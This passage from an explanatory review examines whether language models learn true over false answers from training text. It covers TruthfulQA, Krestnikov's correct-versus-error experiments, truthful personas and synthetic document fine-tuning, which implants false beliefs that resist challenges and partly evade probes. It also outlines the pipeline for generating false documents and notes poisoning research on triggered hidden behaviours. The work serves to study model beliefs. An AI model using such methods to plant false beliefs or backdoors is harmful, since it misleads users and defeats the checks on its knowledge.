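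Textbook style might even make it harder for models to learn that the simple pendulum formula is inaccurate for wide swings. A web page about an old clock could include the formula, a repairer's measurements and a complaint that the two don't match. A model asked to rewrite the page as a textbook passage might keep the formula and drop the complaint. Ordinary benchmarks could miss the loss, since few of their questions are about wide swings. To detect it, researchers could train one model on the web pages and another on the synthetic textbooks, then ask both about pendulums released from 10 and 80 degrees.

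### When clean data teaches the rule

Clean data is most likely to teach a rule when nothing simpler predicts the data equally well. Shuffling the biographies removed an easy way to predict the employer without the name, and limiting the orbit network to two positions removed most of the information it needed to work out the ellipse. A large amount of data didn't remove the shortcut in Vafa and colleagues' experiment. Their model trained on 20 billion tokens, but none of the orbits in them showed one planet disturbing another.

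A small number of exceptions can give the model a reason to learn more. Suppose a corpus gives the periods of many one-metre pendulums, all released from 10 degrees, with the angle stated each time. Every period is 2.01 seconds, so a model that ignores the angle can reach a loss of zero on the period. Now suppose one pendulum in every 100 starts from 60 degrees and has a period of 2.15 seconds. If each period counts as one token, the lowest loss a model can reach without using the angle is

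−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056

A model that uses the angle can still reach zero loss, so gradient descent can now lower the loss by making the model use it. This doesn't guarantee that the model learns the exact law. With only two angles in the corpus, it could memorise one period for each and have no basis for an answer at 45 degrees. Swings of many widths would make such memorising harder.

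Elgin's argument suggests that adding too many exceptions could also hide the pattern the idealisation was meant to show. One exception in 100 pendulums probably wouldn't, because the other 99 would still show the effect of length clearly if the lengths also varied.

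## When the training text contains both true and false answers

The periods of 2.01 and 2.15 seconds in the last example were both correct, because the pendulums swung through different angles. A web corpus also contains real contradictions, such as pages that disagree about whether a heavier bob changes the period. Training pushes a model to give each answer about as often as it appears in the text. But if true answers are easier to predict as a group than false ones, the model could favour the true answers even when both are equally common.

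### Popular misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% includes replies like "No comment", which counted as true. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

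The largest models in each family were usually the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A likely reason is that larger models learn their training text better, including its mistakes. The questions may also have been unusually hard for GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues discarded many that it answered correctly. Phrasing alone can't explain the trend, since larger models did better on similarly phrased questions that didn't involve misconceptions.

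The trend also seems to reverse as models get larger still. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up by Wei and colleagues in which truthfulness fell as models grew and then rose again.

Neither result shows whether next-token training itself makes a model more likely to give true answers, because nobody has counted how often each misconception and its correction appear in the training text. Whether a model repeats a superstition could depend on how often the text states it and how often the text corrects it.

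### How to score a model that only copies frequencies

Krestnikov separates truth from frequency by controlling how often each answer to a mathematical problem appears. His main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution. He trained models on this text from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

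The wrong solutions come in two kinds. For example, the expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error changes a step unpredictably and might give 2x + 11. A coherent error comes from one false rule that the program applies to every problem of that type. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer is 2x + 5, and anyone who knows the rule can work it out.

Researchers usually compare answers in pairs and measure pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability per token than a wrong one. Krestnikov shows that a model can have high pair accuracy without any preference for the truth. Suppose that half the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are divided equally among four possible errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. Its pair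 accuracy is 100% because the correct solution is more likely than any single error, even though the four errors together are just as likely.

The correct share avoids this by adding up the errors. It is the probability a model gives the correct answer, divided by the total it gives the correct answer and every false answer the error generator could have written:

correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false))

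The model that copies frequencies has a correct share of 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%. The share would be the same with two possible errors or 20. In the main corpus, each problem has 12 possible random errors on average, but the text contains only one of them. Whether a model memorises that error or spreads probability over all 12, its correct share is 50% if it gives half of the total probability to the correct solution.

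The multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA* uses a similar score, which divides the total probability of the true reference answers by the total for all reference answers. But people wrote those answers, and nobody knows what a model that merely copied web frequencies would score.

### Random and coherent errors

The table shows Krestnikov's results on the main corpus, averaged over four training runs at each size. A model that only copied the frequencies of answers in its training text would be correct 50% of the time.

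| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12M | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26M | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86M | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, pair accuracy suggests a strong preference for truth at every model size. The correct share shows a preference only at 86 million parameters, where it is 9 points above chance, compared with 37.4 points for pair accuracy.

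The smaller models' low scores don't show that they preferred errors. Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no false solutions and scored them the same way. The largest gave 99.7% of the total to the correct solution, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%, because it was poor at mathematics and spread probability over errors that weren't in its training text. Such mistakes could hide a small preference for the truth. On a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution, the correct solution's share was 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million.

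A correct share of 59% could also arise without a preference for truth, because the measure leaves out answers that aren't on the list. Suppose a model gives 50% probability to the correct solution, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to wrong solutions that the program could never have written. Its correct share would be 0.50/0.85, or 59%. This probably happens more with random errors than with a single false rule, because the exact range of random errors is harder to learn. The 99.7% score makes a large measurement error unlikely for a model trained on clean text, but Krestnikov acknowledges that it doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

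With coherent errors, the models did not favor correct solutions over false ones, because each problem had only one false solution. The scores are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model scored 49.3%. He found the same with a different network design, where scores stayed between 49% and 51% for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

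Models trained with random errors also did better when writing their own solutions. The largest solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for the largest models trained with coherent errors. Part of this gap may come from the same splitting that inflates pair accuracy. Random errors divide probability among different wrong answers, so a model that always writes the most probable next token can arrive at the correct answer.

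### An explanation based on compression

Krestnikov designed the experiments around an idea from information theory. A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, because more predictable text can be stored in a shorter code. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, whereas unrelated errors have to be stored one at a time, so pressure to compress might lead a model to favour the correct rule. A coherent false rule is about as short as the correct one, so the same pressure would favour neither.

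This fits the main results, but it also implies that a model should give more probability to the truth when the false system is more complicated. In one test, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with several and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which the first version of his paper presented as its main evidence. Pair accuracy rose because the false probability was split between two rules, while the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

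In another test, the false rule added a number from a fixed table to a product. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and a longer table gave the model more to store. At 86 million parameters, the model answered correctly 55.6% of the time with one entry and 51.3% with 64, so making the false rule more complicated didn't make correct answers more common.

Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims from the first version: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that models favour the truth at every size, and that coherent errors push models below chance. He still offers compression as a possible interpretation, but his experiments don't measure it.

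The one-entry table is also an exception to the result for coherent errors. Always adding the same number to a product is a single consistent rule, yet the correct share was above 50% at every size. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

Another of Krestnikov's experiments bears on whether true statements are easier to predict because they fit together. He added checks that linked the coherent-error problems to another area of mathematics. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. A false rule might lose its advantage when other text exposes its consequences. But he didn't measure the correct share here, and given the experiment with several rules, pair accuracy alone is weak support for this.

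### Errors the model can predict

Random and coherent errors differ both in how predictable they are and in how many false answers are possible. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov scored models against the same list of about 17 or 18 false answers per problem while changing how the corpus picked one of them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, a pattern that a model could learn like any other rule. Harder versions used the sum of two or three digits, or a sum of all the numbers. No model learned the version that used all the numbers.

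The table shows the share of correct answers on problems that weren't in the training text, using only solutions of equal length. In the row for a single false rule, the list of answers includes just one false answer.

| How the corpus picks the false answer | 474M parameters | 3.08B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
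| From two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No false answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The share of correct answers is above 50% when the model can't predict the errors and below 50% when it easily can. This suggests that models filter out errors they can't predict, whether or not those errors are further from the truth.

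When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the error the pattern selects, the correct answer got 65.1% of their total probability, so the result of 43.4% doesn't mean that the model preferred the false answer. These averages suggest that, across the whole list, the correct answer got about 43% of the probability, the selected error about 23%, and the other errors about a third. The model had learned the pattern only partly. It may have moved towards the false system or become less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov can't tell which, because he saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models. The corpora also contained different problems, so one group of models might have learned the mathematics better than another.

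### When false answers are more common

In these comparisons, true and false solutions are equally common. Krestnikov also varied the proportions, using his smallest models and a coherent false rule.

| Correct to false solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model favours the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 to 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 to 70 | 85.3% |
| 20 to 80 | 90.4% |

These scores are inverted pair accuracy, the share of problems on which a model prefers the false solution. This is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution. A modest majority of false answers in the training text was enough to make the models favour the false rule on most problems. This result is expected given the loss function, and the mathematical correctness of the true rule did not prevent it.

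Random errors were less effective. With four wrong solutions to every correct one, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct ones 20% of the probability. The models with 86 million parameters gave them 36.1% on average, or 31.4% when the solutions were of equal length, so false answers still got most of the probability.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied models that had already learned the correct answers, whereas the models above started with no knowledge. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 items, such as the fastest animal and the atomic number of gold. The passages imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedias and other styles. Some gave the correct answer, and the rest gave a plausible false one, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah.

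When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when 50% of the passages were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were, with a maximum of about 64% in the largest model. According to the abstract, over 55% of answers changed whenever 50% to 100% of the passages were false, but the detailed results show this only for the two highest shares.

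Typically 25–35% of the answers were ambiguous, matching neither alternative. If 30% were ambiguous, the belief rate among the rest was about 10% when 10% of the text was false and 43% when 50% was false. These rates are close to the share of false text, so the models' earlier training gave little protection against this much repetition.

The training text contained only these facts, and the full dataset has about 700 passages for each item, so the percentages don't apply to the web as a whole. In an ordinary corpus, a false claim might appear in one document in a million and still make up half of everything written about its subject. For a rare subject, a few pages could be enough.

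Some of the false answers also depended on how the prompt was worded, at least when the proportion of false text was low. In a sample of responses about the rubber object that hockey players hit, a fill-in-the-blank prompt produced "ball" instead of "puck" after training with 10% false text. A direct question did so only when all of the text was false. Churina and colleagues also found that answers about common facts, such as the cheetah's speed, changed more easily than answers about specialised ones, although one might expect the opposite.

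Research on deliberate poisoning suggests that the number of false documents can matter more than their share of the corpus. Krestnikov cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of planted documents, however large the corpus is. That study concerns hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, so the number needed to change a model's answer about a well-known fact could be quite different.

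### False names in Wikipedia

A preference that depends on the exact rules of mathematics might not carry over to ordinary text. Krestnikov tested this with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, training models on equal amounts of original and altered text. In the coherent version, he replaced names consistently throughout the corpus, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". In the random version, he replaced names inconsistently with others of the same type.

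With consistent replacement, models of all four sizes favoured the original paragraph in 46–49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out the false names. Consistent replacement preserves most of the relations between names. If a history of Paris and France always calls them Tokyo and Japan, it is as coherent as the original, and a model with no access to the world can use little besides coherence to identify the true names.

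With random replacement, the models favoured the original in about 70% of pairs. A model that copied frequencies would favour it in nearly every pair, because a paragraph typically had eight names to replace, so this result isn't evidence of a preference for truth. The share of probability given to the correct name is also a poor measure of this. Even in paragraphs with a single name, there were almost 2,800 possible replacements, and a model trained only on the original text gave the correct name 5.6% of the total probability. The result for consistent replacement is more reliable, though the altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer and Krestnikov couldn't fully correct for this.

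### Truthful personas

On the web, a reader can often guess from a page's style whether it is reliable. Joshi and colleagues propose that models do something similar. They describe web text as the work of many agents, such as a broadcaster or a conspiracy site. Accurate agents tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and as a group they form a truthful persona. A model that recognises this persona from the context can better predict the text that follows. If it then answers a question in the same persona, the answer is more likely to be true, even if the model hasn't seen that particular agent write about the subject.

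Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much a model can gain from this. In their simplified text, each document makes two statements. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise the program picks both answers at random from a very long list. A model that ignores the first statement must always give the true answer to the second a probability of about ρ. A model that can tell from the first statement which kind of document it is reading can be certain of the true answer in one kind and spread its probability over the list in the other. This lowers its average loss on the second answer by

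−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The gain is greatest, at 0.69, when half the documents are true, and falls to 0.056 when 99% are true. A model can therefore lower its loss by keeping track of truth, as long as false statements cluster.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clusters in news articles where annotators had labelled each event as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread at random. This evidence is only indirect, because the labels show whether an event happened, not whether the article's statements are true. For example, an accurate article about two cancelled meetings would contain two events labelled false.

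Joshi and colleagues looked for personas in a real model, Alpaca, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a *TruthfulQA* question would be true, using its activations as it processed the question, before it generated any of the answer. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. This was better than guessing, so something in the question already influenced whether the answer would be true. It could be a persona or a false assumption in the question.

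They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of its answers that an automatic judge rated as true rose from 39.0% to 74.4%. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 9.8%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the increase.

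Part of the improvement may come from a habit of answering "no" rather than from a persona. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in *TruthfulQA*, where many questions contain a false assumption. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers instead clearly lowered the score, to 30.7%.

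Their strongest evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Every equation began with a label for the agent who wrote it, and for each operator, an agent tended to use either the true or the false meaning. In one corpus, some agents were truthful about all four operators and another was untruthful about all four. In a second corpus, each agent was truthful about a different pair of operators.

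The researchers then tested agents that had appeared with only three operators in training. When an agent had told the truth about those three, a model trained on the first corpus gave the true answer for the fourth. A model trained on the second corpus usually gave the false answer, because the most similar agent in its training data was wrong about that operator. Joshi and colleagues also found both the true and the false answer in the model's activations, whichever kind of agent it was imitating. The model apparently worked out both answers and chose between them. This would explain how brief fine-tuning could change its truthfulness on subjects the fine-tuning text never mentioned.

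The arithmetic experiment also shows a limit of the persona hypothesis. The false meaning of each operator is as regular as the true one, and the researchers decided at random which meaning to call true. If they swapped the labels, the training text would stay the same, and so would the model. The model learns that certain agents agree with one another, but the text doesn't show which group is right. A persona helps a model to be accurate only if people who have the features of reliable writers are usually reliable, and if the context leads the model to adopt that persona.

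### Personas and Krestnikov's results

The persona hypothesis explains the result for coherent errors well. In Krestnikov's main corpus, the correct and the false solution follow the same problem in the same format, so nothing in the context indicates which is coming. Both solutions follow a consistent rule. Without a recognisable source, a model can do no better than give each solution half the probability, and the correct share was close to 50%.

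A persona can't explain the correct answer's advantage in the random-error result (59%), because those solutions also follow the problem without any sign of their source. The digit experiment also counts against the persona explanation, because the model can use the digit to predict which false answer to expect, but not whether the solution will be false. The correct share probably changed because a model can learn to predict regular answers but has to spread its probability over irregular ones.

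The two accounts can both be right about web text. Miscopied dates and typing errors are irregular, so a model may give them less weight than their frequency suggests. Astrology, by contrast, has consistent rules, a large literature and its own style. A model can learn to predict it as astrology without treating it as true elsewhere, but Krestnikov's results give no reason to expect training to remove it. Testing both accounts together would require adding signs of reliability, such as the name of a source, to his contradictory problems.

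### What is true and what sounds true

Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the features their models learned track truth or only something that usually accompanies it, such as plausibility. A false claim can sound true because it resembles true ones. For example, many people wrongly believe that a heavier pendulum bob swings faster, and a model that judged claims by plausibility would accept this too.

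Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this on checkpoints of OLMo 3, copies of the model saved at different points during pretraining. Each prompt gave examples of obviously true or false claims labeled "True" or "False", such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to label a less obvious claim, either a true one that sounds false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or a false one that many people believe, such as that frogs are reptiles.

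The scores repeatedly rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily. One checkpoint could label claims by their truth and the next by how they sounded. Wen and colleagues found the same instability in other tests where a simple pattern competes with the correct answer. One of these tests uses a series of subtractions and additions whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3. On this test, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

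The test measures which rule a model picks up from the examples rather than what it knows. "Label the true claims" and "label the plausible claims" both fit the obvious examples perfectly, so a model could know the length of Mercury's day and still follow the second rule. A tendency to answer "True" would also affect the scores, since every surprising truth is labeled "True" and every misconception is labeled "False". Asking the checkpoints directly about Mercury and frogs, without examples, would help separate a change in knowledge from a change in the rule.

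A single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about whether pretraining favours truth. Two researchers could run this test on two checkpoints of the same model, saved 20 billion training tokens apart, and reach opposite conclusions.

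## Training a finished model on consistent false documents

The mixed corpora contained conflicting true and false answers. Synthetic document fine-tuning removes that conflict by training a finished model on thousands of documents that all presuppose the same false claim. The main obstacle to the model adopting the claim is then what it already learned in pretraining.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues set out the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025) and tested it on 12 false claims. They adapted their technique for generating documents from earlier studies by Greenblatt, Marks and their colleagues. They also had practical uses in mind, such as replacing a model's knowledge of how to make a poison with instructions that are useless. Slocum and colleagues refined the method later in 2025 and tested it more thoroughly. Wang and Marks also supervised that study,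 so it isn't an independent check on the first.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In this world, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
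3. For each type, the model proposes specific documents. One might be a textbook chapter on preheating ovens.
4. The model writes full documents for each proposal, with the description in its prompt.
5. The model criticises each draft and rewrites it, removing contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens. Generating them costs about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, is 150,000 times as large as a set of 40,000 documents.

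Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting the drafts greatly strengthened the implanted belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the description. Some drafts therefore contradicted it, and rewriting corrected those contradictions. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of rewriting helped but a second did not.

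Before training, the researchers put the same short tag at the start of every false document and mask it, which means that the loss excludes the tag's tokens. The model reads the tag but isn't trained to write it. They also add 40,000 ordinary web documents without the tag, one for each false document. The model can therefore learn that text about very hot ovens follows the tag, while other text seldom mentions such ovens. Without the tag and the web text, fine-tuned models brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The models also express the belief in ordinary conversations, so it doesn't depend on the tag.

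Most of the experiments use Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tune it with low-rank adaptation, usually training on each document once.

### Twenty-four false claims and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, usually implanting each in its own copy of the model. They sorted the claims by how plausible each was likely to be to the model.

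| Class | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf. | Reports of a recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024. | Nothing in the training data |

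The researchers compared fine-tuning with two other methods. One was to use a system prompt, which is text that a model reads before the conversation starts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the one that worked best in context comparison, where the model has to choose between the true and the false description. This persuasive prompt worked better than pasting the false description into the prompt.

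The third method, AlphaEdit, edits the weights directly. It treats the weight matrix W of one layer as a store of facts. Given the activations k for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, the matrix returns activations for the matching object, such as 350°F. AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ to the matrix such that

(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK = 0

where v stands for the activations of the new object, 450°F, and K contains activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition keeps the change from affecting what the layer does with those samples.

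This editing method works on short statements with one subject and one object, so the researchers had to break each description into single sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough but doesn't identify the amendment. A longer sentence can identify it, but then the activations for the subject also contain information about the rest of the sentence, and the edit links the new object to all of that information. Making many differently worded edits for each sentence didn't consistently improve the results.

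### Using a false claim and defending it

Fine-tuned and prompted models both applied the false claims widely in practical tasks, though they applied the egregious ones much less. They also applied false claims when answering questions about indirect consequences. For example, when asked whether a finance degree should include courses in psychology and neuroscience, the prompted model and the model fine-tuned on the Fibonacci falsehood both recommended them and cited the invented research on traders. The edited model suggested a mixture of courses and didn't mention the research. The false law of gravity also changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

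AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one part of a description without the rest. The comparison is hard for a method built to replace one object with another, and it doesn't show that AlphaEdit fails at that simpler task.

Fine-tuning may also spread a claim less reliably in smaller models. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to examine related beliefs after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the implanted claims didn't always strongly affect related beliefs. In a three-billion-parameter model, they strongly affected related beliefs but also changed unrelated ones.

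Fine-tuning and prompting gave very different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged models on the false claim that Kansas voters had passed an abortion amendment. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model that its training had included something false, it still answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information". The prompted model answered that voters had defeated it. The researchers also asked for the errors in a text containing the claim. The prompted model gave the real result, with 59% of voters against, while the fine-tuned model questioned only a detail about the abortion ban that supposedly followed.

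Most other claims showed the same pattern. Warning the fine-tuned models about false training only slightly lowered their belief rates, and they usually failed to find the falsehood in a text unless the claim was among the least plausible. Asking in other languages or adding distracting clauses made no difference. In debates, the models often argued back with details from the invented description. When the researchers pointed out a fact that contradicted the claim, the models often replied that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding". This reply counts as robustness because it preserves the claim, but it doesn't show good reasoning because it leaves the objection unanswered.

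Teaching a model about the method first didn't lower its belief rates either. The researchers trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article about synthetic documents, then on the false documents.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar difference between training and prompting. It describes a method that combines the two by fine-tuning a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact with the fact itself in the system prompt. This produced stronger beliefs than prompting alone, but they gave way under repeated objections. Beliefs were more robust in 25 comparison models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, each on 10,000 documents about one fact.

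### Longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making Qwen3-32B reason for longer, which gives a model more chances to notice a contradiction, but none consistently reduced its belief in the false claims. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on more plausible ones.

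This test covered only six claims, and the law of gravity wasn't one of them. The two egregious claims were about cakes and comments in computer code. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning their own beliefs. If so, the result shows that this model didn't use the extra time to look for the falsehood, and a model trained to examine its beliefs might do better.

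### What the probes found

For all but the most egregious claims, the standard probe classed the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. But it gave much the same result for prompted models, which abandoned their claims easily, so passing the probe doesn't show that a model holds a claim more firmly than something it has just read in a prompt. The probe distinguished trained from prompted models better when the models were warned that they had learned something false, because its belief rate fell further for the prompted models.

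The adversarial probe, which learns from examples of implanted falsehoods, was harder to pass. It detected most of the falsehoods implanted by fine-tuning, but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. When Slocum and colleagues removed the implanted true facts from its training data, the probe detected the events before the cutoff better, though two of the five still largely passed. Fine-tuning evidently leaves traces of where a claim came from, in addition to any traces of whether it is true.

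These results come from Llama 3.1 8B, with 40 facts implanted at once and no web text in the training data. The larger models in the behavioural tests each learned one claim alongside ordinary text, so their internal representations could differ.

### Events after the cutoff

The strongest results are for events after the model's training cutoff, but they are also the easiest to misread, because the original model's answers already agreed with many of the falsehoods before any fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and implanted versions in which they hadn't happened. Newsworthy events tend to be surprising, so a model trained before they happened may assign a higher probability to the false version.

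Suppose the original model sides with a false claim 70% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 95% of the time. Fine-tuning then accounts for only 25 percentage points of the 95% belief rate. Wang and colleagues found that belief rates on their multiple-choice questions overstated the effect of fine-tuning in the same way. The original model also refused to answer many open-ended questions, which makes the comparison between the two models even less certain.

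The probe results need the same caution. Nothing in pretraining contradicted the claim that the uprising in Syria had failed, so the model had no earlier knowledge of the outcome for a probe to detect. Events before the cutoff are a better test of whether fine-tuning can override what a model has learned. Three of the five passed the adversarial probe, which is interesting, but the sample is small.

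### Cakes, gravity and the limits of plausibility

The claims about cakes and gravity are both classed as egregious, but the cake claim conflicts with much less other knowledge. An oven can easily reach 450°F, and the generated texts include reasons for using that temperature. According to one, the heat gives a dark crust and makes the cake rise quickly and evenly. A model can accept all this with little change to its other knowledge of ovens.

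When Qwen3-32B reasoned about the question, its output described 350°F as common advice but still gave the implanted temperature, 450°F, as the correct one. The original knowledge was therefore still available in some form, unless the synthetic documents had mentioned 350°F as a common mistake.

An inverse-cube law of gravity is much harder to fit with the rest of physics. Doubling the distance between two bodies would divide the force by eight instead of four. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is, so if gravity at the surface kept its real strength, the false law would make the pull on the Moon 60 times weaker than it is. The Moon's orbit would then take √60 times as long, or about seven months instead of 27 days. A model that has learned how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth could use that fact to reject the law, if it makes the connection.

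Slocum and colleagues' gravity model used the false law in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly applied the false law in a problem but picked the true one when given both descriptions. One explanation is that a physics problem requires a formula, and fine-tuning had made the false one likely, whereas a request for criticism leads the model to compare the formula with other things it has learned.

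Another result supports this explanation. When Slocum and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models a persuasive system prompt, belief in the egregious claims fell significantly. Arguing further for an absurd claim may only draw attention to it.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that the main problem is measurement. It describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The gravity model fits that description well, since its answer depended on the task. Averaging its results over several tests would hide this and give a middling belief rate.

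To predict which claims would take hold, Slocum and colleagues first asked the original model to rate how plausible each one was, but these ratings were weak predictors. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in two-option questions predicted the results better. If it gave the true option 0.60 and the false one 0.15, for instance, the false option's share would be 0.15/0.75, or 20%. A measure based on these probabilities accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between the 24 claims on most tests (r² near 0.6).

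This is good evidence that plausibility matters, but part of the relationship may exist because a claim that the original model already rates as likely will probably score well after fine-tuning, even if the documents have little effect. Predicting the *increase* in belief would be a fairer test of how easy a claim is to implant, although a claim that starts at 70% can't rise by more than 30 points.

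### What makes the documents work

Models usually began to favor the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. At 10,000 documents, belief in subtle claims and in events before the cutoff was already high on direct questions, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

Repeating a small set of documents is often enough to teach a model a plausible claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the number of different documents, so the model trained on each one more often. This hardly affected belief in plausible claims but weakened belief in egregious ones. One egregious claim was that code reviewers routinely skip any code marked with an "ignore below" comment. Belief in it on open-ended questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

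Training on varied documents mainly helps models answer indirect questions. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description did much worse on these. Wang and colleagues had earlier compared training on a million tokens of paraphrases with training on a million tokens of documents, and found little difference on the context comparison test. That test states the claim openly, so it could easily miss the benefit of varied documents.

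Synthetic documents vary in content as well as wording, unlike the reworded biographies. A textbook might explain why bakers use a certain temperature, while a news article might report what happened when one bakery didn't. Training on both gives the model practice connecting the claim to different subjects. Synthetic documents also worked better than explanatory text that simply stated the claim, even when the two sets had the same number of tokens.

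Varied documents still need to be consistent. Slocum and colleagues had Claude improve different features of a set of poor documents. Making the documents agree with the description helped substantially, as did stating the claim more directly, but making them more realistic mattered much less. Wang and colleagues also found that synthetic documents taught models about true recent events roughly as well as real news articles did, with the two sets matched for length.

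Replacing technical language with everyday wording reduced belief on some tests, most clearly in context comparison, where the descriptions themselves are technical. The plainer words may have caused this, but the rewriting also made many documents more generic. The web pages rewritten in plain English had the same problem. Changing only the vocabulary while keeping every detail would separate the two possible causes.

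Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the loss covered both the user's messages and the replies. Belief was weaker when the user's messages were masked, as they usually are.

False claims were no harder to implant in larger models. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Belief in the claims was high at nearly every size on open-ended questions, and it rose with size on multiple-choice questions and context comparison. A larger model has more prior knowledge that contradicts a false claim, but it also learns more from the same documents, and the second effect seems to have been at least as strong.

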